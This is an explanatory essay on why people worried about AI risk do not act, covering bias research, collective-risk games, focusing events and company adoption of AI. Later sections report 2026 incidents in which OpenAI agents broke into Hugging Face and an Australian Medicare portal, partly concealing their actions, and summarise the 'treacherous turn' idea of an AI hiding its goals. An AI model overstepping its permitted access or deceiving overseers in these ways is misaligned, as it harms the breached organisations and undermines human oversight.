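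Disagreement can also make people doubt all the numbers. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to focus on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Grace replies that every policy, including a decision to rush ahead, involves a guess about the future. She also thinks the survey disproves the reassuring belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

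The written explanations from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggest a narrower disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. But panelists disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

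## Why people who are worried do not act

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but very few treated it as their most important issue in the midterms. Psychologists have studied several biases that could keep worried people from acting. Economists tend to offer a simpler explanation, that one person's effort takes up an evening and changes almost nothing. It matters which explanation is right, because a better message might overcome a bias but can't make one person's effort more effective.

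### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to mind harm caused by action more than equal or greater harm caused by inaction. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Any rate below 10 would make the child safer, but most people set a limit well below that, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 raises her child's risk of death by 4 in 10,000.

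Later researchers disagreed about how strong omission bias is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found little sign of it in 2003 when they asked about vaccination in a different way. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled experiments on the bias and found a moderate average effect that varied a lot between studies.

The vaccine experiment has no well-known counterpart for AI, and it isn't obvious what the result would be. A voter who campaigns for a slowdown might feel responsible if it delayed a cancer drug, but not if she kept quiet and AI caused a disaster. Yet building a superintelligence is also an action, so omission bias could make people oppose it. The bias favours inaction mainly among people who see AI progress as happening by itself and regulation as interference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that its respondents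 saw technological change as something that happens to them.

### The smoke-filled room

In the late 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were sitting. According to Yudkowsky's *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. That figure would have been 98% if each student had been as likely to act as a student alone (1 − 0.25³). When one student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

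One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because someone else could. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately suspect that something is wrong but take each other's calm as a sign that it isn't. Pluralistic ignorance probably explains more of the smoke experiment, since the students were in danger themselves and had reason to leave regardless of what the others did.

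Darley and Latané also ran an experiment in which students sat in separate rooms, so other people's calm faces could not have misled them. Over an intercom, they heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening went to help before the recording ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and to 31% in the largest group.

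Other researchers have found the same pattern many times. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O’Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, *The Bystander-Effect*, also found that the presence of others makes people less likely to help. But the effect was weaker in dangerous situations, according to *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*.

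In one experiment, having company deterred people from helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with company did, according to the magazine *The Psychologist*. When he was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%. Pollozek, Greitemeyer and colleagues had predicted this in *The unresponsive bystander*, reasoning that people recognise a serious emergency faster and are more to blame if they ignore it.

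A larger crowd can also make it more likely that someone helps, even if each person in it is less likely to. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Somebody intervened in nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present, although even a calming touch counted (PsyPost, *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene*). This is compatible with the earlier experiments. If a lone bystander has a 50% chance of helping and each of ten bystanders independently has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten helps is 89%.

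That is less reassuring for AI. One person can stop a fight, but a campaign for a new law needs thousands. The danger from AI is also less clear, more like smoke than a violent man, because experts still argue about how serious it is. People may also leave the problem to those experts. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they thought someone more competent was there.

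Pluralistic ignorance can explain inaction on AI only if worried people underestimate how many others are worried. Americans make this mistake about climate change. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported in 2022 that 66 to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American guessed 37 to 43%. In an experiment by Peter Andre and colleagues, telling Americans how many of their compatriots were trying to fight climate change raised donations to the cause. A similar test for AI would be cheap, because polls already provide the true figure.

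### Dangers that seem distant or slow

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels in time, space or likelihood. In experiments that Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published in 1998, students choosing between assignments cared more about how interesting the work was if it was weeks away, and more about how difficult it was if it was close. By the same logic, people might support AI safety in the abstract but lose interest once someone asks them to spend a Saturday working on it.

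Many experiments have found that distance makes people think more abstractly, but this doesn't show that making a danger feel closer gets people to act. In a 2023 review of research on how distant climate change feels, Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded that most people already see it as close, and that making it feel even closer doesn't reliably lead them to do more. Researchers could test this for AI by telling one group that some experts fear a loss of control within three years and another that some experts fear it within thirty, both of which are true.

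People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), showed people a pollution index that nearly tripled each year and asked them to estimate its value five years later. About two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. The finding has held up well. Early in the Covid pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans pictured infections growing in a roughly straight line, and that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing.

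People can make the same error about AI. In the earlier example, the length of task that AI agents can complete triples every year, so half an hour becomes 13.5 hours after three years. Someone who saw it rise from 10 to 30 minutes in a year and expected another 20 minutes every year would predict only 90 minutes. AI progress might slow down, though, so a low forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. Misjudging growth might explain why worried people think they have plenty of time, but not why they do nothing.

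### Fear without a remedy

In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students pamphlets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The extra fear made little difference to how many students went for an injection. About 28% of students went if their pamphlet included a campus map showing the health centre and urged them to plan a time to go, compared with 3% of those whose pamphlet lacked these instructions. The instructions did little for students who hadn't also read about the danger.

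The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte developed in 1992, accounts for results like these. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore it if it seems minor. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). They try to control the danger if they believe both, but if they doubt either one, they try to control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it.

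Witte and Mike Allen pooled about a hundred studies in 2000 and found support for the theory. Strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also learned about an effective response, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't. A larger review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, covering more than 27,000 people, also found that describing an effective response helped, but it found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. A warning without a remedy may therefore have no effect, but there is little evidence that it makes people do less than they would have without it.

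Most of these studies concerned health, where people can protect themselves. A student can get a tetanus injection, but she can't make herself safe from a runaway AI by changing her own habits. Self-efficacy may not be the main problem, since she can easily sign a petition but may doubt that it will work.

Some focus group participants in July and August 2026 had doubts of this kind. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported that some liberals expected companies to flout AI rules or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if America did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Under Witte's theory, a credible way to enforce the rules might do more to mobilise these people than a more frightening description of the danger.

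A warning could make a remedy seem less effective. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, readers had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the difference between the questions may explain some of the drop. A better experiment would separately vary what people read about the threat and the remedy, then count how many in each group did something about AI.

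### Whether extinction messages fail

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for three reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. People also struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

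An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which messages about AI risk people found most compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition. It used three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

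This is useful evidence about which message to put on a leaflet, but it doesn't show that extinction messages fail. The method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all six had moved people to act. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether participants later signed anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could write about extinction, and one message can distort a small sample. For example, a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

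Jobs, the winning theme, may not mobilise people either. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The three reasons are less well supported than the survey findings. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these psychological effects for AI. The claim about death comes from terror management theory, and the large Many Labs 4 project failed to reproduce one of that theory's best-known effects in 2022. The third reason relies on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But someone may remember a message about her job better than one about extinction and still act on the one about extinction.

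Campaigns against nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with the theory, since they mobilised huge numbers of people by warning of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people could picture nuclear war because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. That is plausible, but it suggests that people fail to act because they lack vivid examples, not because they generally refuse to think about death.

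Other experiments show that extinction messages can change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, while others read headlines about present harms or benefits, or saw none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

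Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent evidence for the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. In a larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, which fits the finding that messages about jobs and children were more compelling.

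The catastrophe articles that Hou and colleagues used had a clearer effect on people's overall view of AI. Asked the same question before and after reading, people thought AI was worse for society the second time. Their views on losing control of AI didn't clearly change. Kestin and Soares also found no sign of defensiveness in their self-selected Harvard audience. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, though people who avoid the subject had probably stayed away.

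Engagious found that the choice of evidence can matter more than whether a message mentions catastrophe. In July, its script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as fearmongering. The groups were small and the script changed in other ways too, so the incident may not fully explain the different reaction. Participants had also supported the proposed rules in July whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to persuade people to worry about one first.

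### Wanting AI and not using it

Some people fear falling behind with AI more than they fear AI itself, and they may not act on that fear either. Jones-Jang argues in *AI fear of missing out (AI FOMO)* that it often produces "desire without action". People who fear missing out on social media can relieve the feeling by logging on, but those who fear missing out on AI may think it is indispensable and still feel incapable of mastering it. They have high response efficacy (they believe using AI would help) but low self-efficacy (they doubt they can use it well). The reverse is true of a worried citizen who could easily sign a petition but doubts it would work. Jones-Jang suggests that people with AI FOMO may come to envy colleagues who use AI well, or dismiss those colleagues' achievements as the machine's work.

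Surveys support part of this account. *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 557 American adults by the psychologist Chi-Lin Yu. More than one in nine scored high on fear of missing out on AI. People who did better on a 20-question test of AI knowledge were less afraid of missing out, as one would expect if the fear comes from feeling incapable. Income and education made no difference, although Jones-Jang thinks unequal resources and training contribute to the problem.

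Other studies suggest that people do act on the fear. *The Comparative Trap* surveyed 396 Chinese users of generative AI. Those with more FOMO became more absorbed in using it and were more likely to see it as irreplaceable, and both were associated with problematic use. However, the survey excluded people who had never used generative AI, who are the most likely to want it without using it. *I Cannot Miss It for the World* (2024) found that students with more FOMO had more favourable attitudes to ChatGPT, but people can have a favourable attitude whether or not they act on the fear.

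A fairer test would be to recruit non-users who fear falling behind and offer training to a randomly chosen half. If Jones-Jang is right, many of those who receive it should start using AI. That result would also matter for protest, because refusing to use AI is one of the few protests a person can make alone, and someone afraid of falling behind is unlikely to make it.

### When doing nothing makes sense

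People who do nothing about AI may have good reasons. According to *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior*, people often decide whether to help by implicitly weighing the downsides and benefits. Barleben and O'Mahony mention a feminist critic who objected that bystander research treats every failure to intervene as a personal failing, when some bystanders have reason to fear for their safety or distrust the police.

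Suppose a law would cut every American's risk of dying in an AI disaster by one in a thousand, and a woman would pay $10,000 for that reduction in her own risk. Writing to her representative takes time worth $20 and raises the chance that the law passes by one in a million. Her own expected gain from writing is one cent, so if she cares only about herself, writing isn't worth her time.

But the law would protect about 340 million people. If she cares about each of them as much as herself, her letter is worth $3.4 million. It is worth writing even if she cares about a stranger only 1/170,000 as much as herself. Self-interest can explain her inaction. But many people who worry about AI say they worry about humanity, and on these numbers they should write the letter.

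The conclusion depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. If the chance were one in a trillion, the letter would be worth only $3.40 even to a perfect altruist, who would have better uses for her time. People who think politicians ignore letters may believe the chance is about that small. They could be wrong about politics without having any of the biases above.

Well over a hundred million Americans vote in national elections, though hardly any would if they acted purely out of self-interest. Many citizens will evidently go to a little trouble for a cause when they see doing so as a duty or a habit. Voting has a fixed date and a familiar procedure, and most people know someone else who votes, whereas acting on AI risk has none of these advantages.

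### Telling bias from calculation

Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time for people who already say they are worried.

| What researchers change | If people are calculating | If a bias is holding them back |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell people that their representative is undecided and votes next week** | More act, because each letter counts for more | Little change under omission bias |
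| **Make people answer yes or no to a petition instead of letting them ignore it** | Little change, if signing was already easy | More sign under omission bias, because declining becomes an action |
| **Tell people that more of their neighbours are worried than they thought** | Little change, or fewer act because others will do the work | More act under pluralistic ignorance |
| **Give a frightening message with no remedy** | People do nothing but still accept the danger | People avoid or deny the danger, as Witte's theory predicts |

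The last row is especially informative because someone who has concluded that she can't help has no reason to persuade herself that the danger isn't real. If worried people rated the danger lower after a frightening message, or turned down a free article about the risk, they would probably be managing their fear.

Research on other causes suggests that learning what others are doing may encourage some kinds of action and discourage others. Davide Cantoni and colleagues, in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), surveyed students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march and told some of them how many others planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, which is consistent with leaving the work to others. In the climate experiment by Andre and colleagues, learning that others were doing more than expected made people donate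 more. The difference may be that people feel less needed at a march they expect to be large, but see donating as doing their fair share.

Any such test for AI should measure what people do rather than what they say they would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) is a good model, although it studied persuasion by chatbots. Participants talked to a chatbot and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. In one of the studies, they could also donate part of their payment or do a tedious clicking task that earned three pence a click for the organisation behind the petition.

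The local votes against data centres don't show whether worried people fail to act because they think it isn't worth the effort or because they see no remedy. Voting took little effort and was effective, so people would have voted the same way in either case.

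## Whether a clear warning comes in time and is heeded

Some people who worry about AI but do nothing may be waiting for a clearer sign of danger. A government that puts off regulation is relying on one too. In the earlier worked example, waiting was the better choice only if the government had at least a 72% chance of noticing a real danger and acting on it before the worst happened. Nobody can measure that chance for AI, but laboratory games, past disasters and the AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of whether 72% is realistic.

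### A game with a known danger

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, describes a game about shared danger in which six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability they knew from the start.

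A fair share of the target was €20 each. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group missed the target | Expected payout if everyone gave €20 | Expected payout if nobody gave | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk of loss, the students had good reason to keep their money. But at 90%, cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing, and half the groups still failed to reach the target. Most of those groups only just missed it, so their members gave up nearly half their money and then probably lost the rest.

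They failed partly because each student did best if the others filled the account. A student who gave €10 would go home with €30 if the group still succeeded. When some students held back in the early rounds, not all of the others were willing to cover the shortfall. As in an assurance game, giving also made sense only for students who expected the group to succeed, and they had no way to discuss it. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which letting players communicate improved results, although it didn't change the behavior of committed free riders.

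### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to give, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, with ten chips available at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each also had €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip the group bought earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost around €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

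| Chips the group needed | Loss per person for missing the target | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **150** | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Between 100 and 200** | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Between 100 and 200** | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, even though each student would have finished with €30 if everyone had bought every chip and only €16 if nobody had bought any.

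Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else has bought 15, a student who skips her last €1 chip loses €15. But if the group needs somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. With the €0.05 bonus, the chip brings her €0.20, so she is better off keeping her euro, even though the chip is worth €2 to the whole group.

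Not knowing the threshold also made students' promises less reliable. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the two versions where they didn't know it, 82% and 75% bought fewer than they had pledged.

By the same arithmetic, buying a €1 chip is in a player's own interest only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour did change around such a dividing line. No group avoided the loss when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, but four in ten did when it was 10 wide, according to Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

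Hurlstone, White and Newell then tested whether a warning partway through could help groups avoid the loss. They had 240 people in Australia play a version of Milinski's game in which players could make non-binding pledges. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the same wide range but received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 didn't help, and the chance was 38%. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%, although with only ten groups in each version this could be luck. Only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed they avoided the loss, although reaching it would have cost the average player less than $2 more.

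A 2018 modelling paper, *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, compared waiting with acting early. In its model, waiting succeeded only if players knew when they had to contribute and could remove the risk by contributing.

### From students to companies and states

For AI, the threshold might be the level of ability at which people can no longer control a system. Experts disagree about whether such systems are years or decades away, so their uncertainty looks much more like the wide ranges in these games than the narrow ones. If the results apply to AI, disagreement about how close the danger is does more harm than disagreement about whether losing control would kill everyone or only do terrible damage.

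The games leave out several things that make cooperation on AI harder. All the players knew that a threshold existed and that enough money would keep them safe, while many people doubt that either is true of AI. A student who held back money gained a few euros, but a developer that races might win most of a market. Companies and governments also answer to shareholders and voters, who may punish them for conceding more than a rival does.

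Other differences make the games look too pessimistic. Unlike the students, governments can change the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out and so gave each country a reason to join if it expected others to. People are also more generous than self-interest predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that selfish players in the uncertain version of the game would give about $11 per group, but the groups gave $101. The games are therefore a better guide to which kind of uncertainty damages cooperation than to how often real negotiations will fail.

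### Disasters that brought rules and one that didn't

Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), described such events as sudden, rare and harmful, and said the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. He found that they change policy more when an organised group is ready to use them. In the United States, scientists and engineers had long pushed for earthquake safety, but no comparable group had pushed for hurricane safety. John Kingdon had similarly argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis opens a brief window in which people who already have a proposal can get it adopted.

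American drug law changed after a clear warning. In October 1937, doctors began reporting deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing whether it was safe. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The law didn't require a safety test, and officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. Versions of a bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. In June 1938, eight months after the first reports, a new law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

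After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments quickly agreed on rules for reporting accidents but took much longer to agree on plant safety. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that required countries to notify each other of accidents whose radiation might cross borders. They could move fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on such notification. They didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

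Industrial dust explosions in the United States had much less effect. In 2006 the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, counted 281 dust fires and explosions that had killed 119 workers over 25 years, and it recommended a national standard. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The federal workplace safety agency began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

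The board had identified both the cause and a remedy, so ignorance can't explain this failure. But dust explosions usually kill a few workers at a time, in industries as different as sugar and metal, and a standard would have imposed costs on many businesses. By contrast, almost any family could have bought the elixir. Fallout from Chernobyl landed on many countries, and promising to report accidents required very little of their governments. If AI follows the same pattern, a warning event is more likely to produce rules on reporting incidents than limits on what developers may build.

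Three cases can't establish a general rule. History may also look more encouraging than it should, because people remember a disaster that led to a famous law better than one that led to nothing.

### Whether the first serious accident could be the last

All these disasters left people alive to write better rules. Some advocates of early action argue that an AI disaster may not, because the first serious failure could be irreversible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while people can stop it and acts on those goals once they can't, so even years of good behaviour would not be evidence of safety.

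One reply is that such an AI would have to judge its own strength correctly. Developers are building many systems of different abilities, and some would probably act too soon and fail. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since people caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face even though the agents tried to hide what they had done. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, those agents were trying to solve the tasks in their evaluation. Catching agents that broke rules to finish a task isn't strong evidence that people would catch an AI that was patiently concealing a goal of its own.

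Failures that end harmlessly can also make people less careful. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to booster rocket seals on several shuttle flights that landed safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers gradually accepted damage that their original standards would have ruled out. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

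The more warnings a government needs before it acts, the more likely it is that an unrecoverable incident will come first. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious AI incident has a one in ten chance of being unrecoverable. A government that acts after the first recoverable incident has a 90% chance of getting its warning in time. The chance falls to 73% (0.9³) if it needs three, barely above the 72% in the worked example, and to 66% if it needs four. Waiting could therefore be reckless for a government that needs four warnings, even if it would be sensible for one that responds to the first.

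Leaders might also be convinced without a disaster, because an unrecoverable one would kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. However, Britain and the United States responded by trying to build a bomb before Germany did, so leaders who understand a danger may still choose to race.

### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Both break-ins are close to what advocates of waiting mean by a warning event.

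| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| **OpenAI noticed** | By 12 August | 19 July |
| **OpenAI told the victim** | 10 September | 20 July |
| **Public learned of a breach** | About 24 September | 16 July |
| **Public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible** | About 24 September | 21 July |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until three days after Hugging Face went public, so the first warning came from the victim, which happened to be watching its own systems closely.

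The Australian government learned late of a breach of its Medicare portal. Documents released by its parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took at least 29 days to email the agency responsible, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach for nine days.

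The Australian breach happened first but became public two months after the Hugging Face incident did. People who learned about the Hugging Face incident in July could reasonably have thought it was the first of its kind when they judged the danger. The Australian breach also doesn't fit Birkland's description of a focusing event, because the developer knew about it weeks before the government did, and the government knew before the public.

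### What changed afterwards

By the end of September, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to a Quinnipiac University poll, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But 80% had already supported safety rules when Gallup asked a similar question in 2025, so the incidents may have changed people's priorities more than their opinions about regulation. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after a week of public warnings about AI.

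OpenAI became more open in some respects, but its disclosures were uneven. It published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and searched old records for other breaches, which is how it found the one at Australia's Medicare. It took public responsibility for the Hugging Face attack two days after noticing something was wrong, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the breach. It was much slower to disclose the Medicare breach, which nobody else knew about. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that it had taken "way too long". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response.

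Ortutay and Sanders report that when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, President Trump opposed it because he feared China would gain an advantage. A government can notice a warning and still decide that falling behind is more dangerous.

Australia has gone furthest in proposing new law in response to the breaches. On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce safety standards for every frontier developer operating in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Developers would have to report incidents quickly or face financial penalties, though the government hadn't said how large these would be. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, whose findings remain unpublished. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After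 OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting.

None of this was law by early December. Congress took eight months to act after the elixir deaths, so this isn't slow by historical standards. Australia also had a plan ready, as Kingdon would expect, because the government was already considering AI safety legislation for 2027. It is unclear whether the government will keep its promises once attention moves elsewhere, and whether developers will comply with the rules of a country that buys only a small share of their products.

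A duty to report incidents would have solved only part of the problem in the Medicare case. OpenAI told the agency 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, its security team hadn't identified the incident, so OpenAI couldn't have reported it. The planned standards would also require developers to keep security controls in place while they build and test models, which might have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

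## Whether companies adopt AI on evidence or from fear of rivals

Australia's planned rules are for companies that develop AI. Most other companies decide for themselves how quickly to adopt it, and how much they would lose by slowing down depends on their reasons for buying it. If they have seen it work, they would lose something valuable, but if they mainly fear their rivals, many would lose little as long as those rivals slowed down too.

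### What chief executives say

In IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives, 64% said that fear of falling behind leads them to buy some technologies before they understand their value, and 65% said they favour AI uses based on return on investment. At least 29% must have given both answers (64 + 65 − 100), which isn't necessarily a contradiction. A company can choose nine projects for their returns and rush into a tenth because a competitor has one. The 64% figure doesn't measure how much companies spend because of this fear.

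Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* reports that 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared missing opportunities through lack of investment. UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They’re Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds* describes this as a sharp rise from 53% a year earlier, but the two figures probably come from different questions. In Cisco's *CEOs Embrace AI, But Knowledge Gaps Threaten Strategic Decisions and Growth* (2025), 53% worried that they were losing competitive advantage through lack of investment in technology. Two-thirds were concerned about the opportunity costs of not investing more. That wording is closer to the 2026 wording, and on that comparison the fear of missing out hardly changed.

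Cisco's pollsters also conducted the 2025 survey over the holidays, between 24 December and 2 January, so some heads of large companies may not have answered it themselves.

Like IBM, Cisco benefits when executives fear falling behind, because it sells the networks that AI runs on. In the foreword to IBM's report, IBM vice chairman Gary Cohn wrote that leaders who don't use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". Cisco's product chief, Jeetu Patel, predicted that any business that didn't become an AI company would become "irrelevant".

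The survey questions may also exaggerate the fear. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and few chief executives would say they have invested enough in everything. Anna Tavis of New York University, quoted in HCAMag's *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing*, points out that "underinvesting" could refer to new tools or to helping staff adapt. Pollsters would learn more by asking how much of last year's AI budget the company would have spent if none of its competitors used AI.

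### How many companies use AI

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly 90% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

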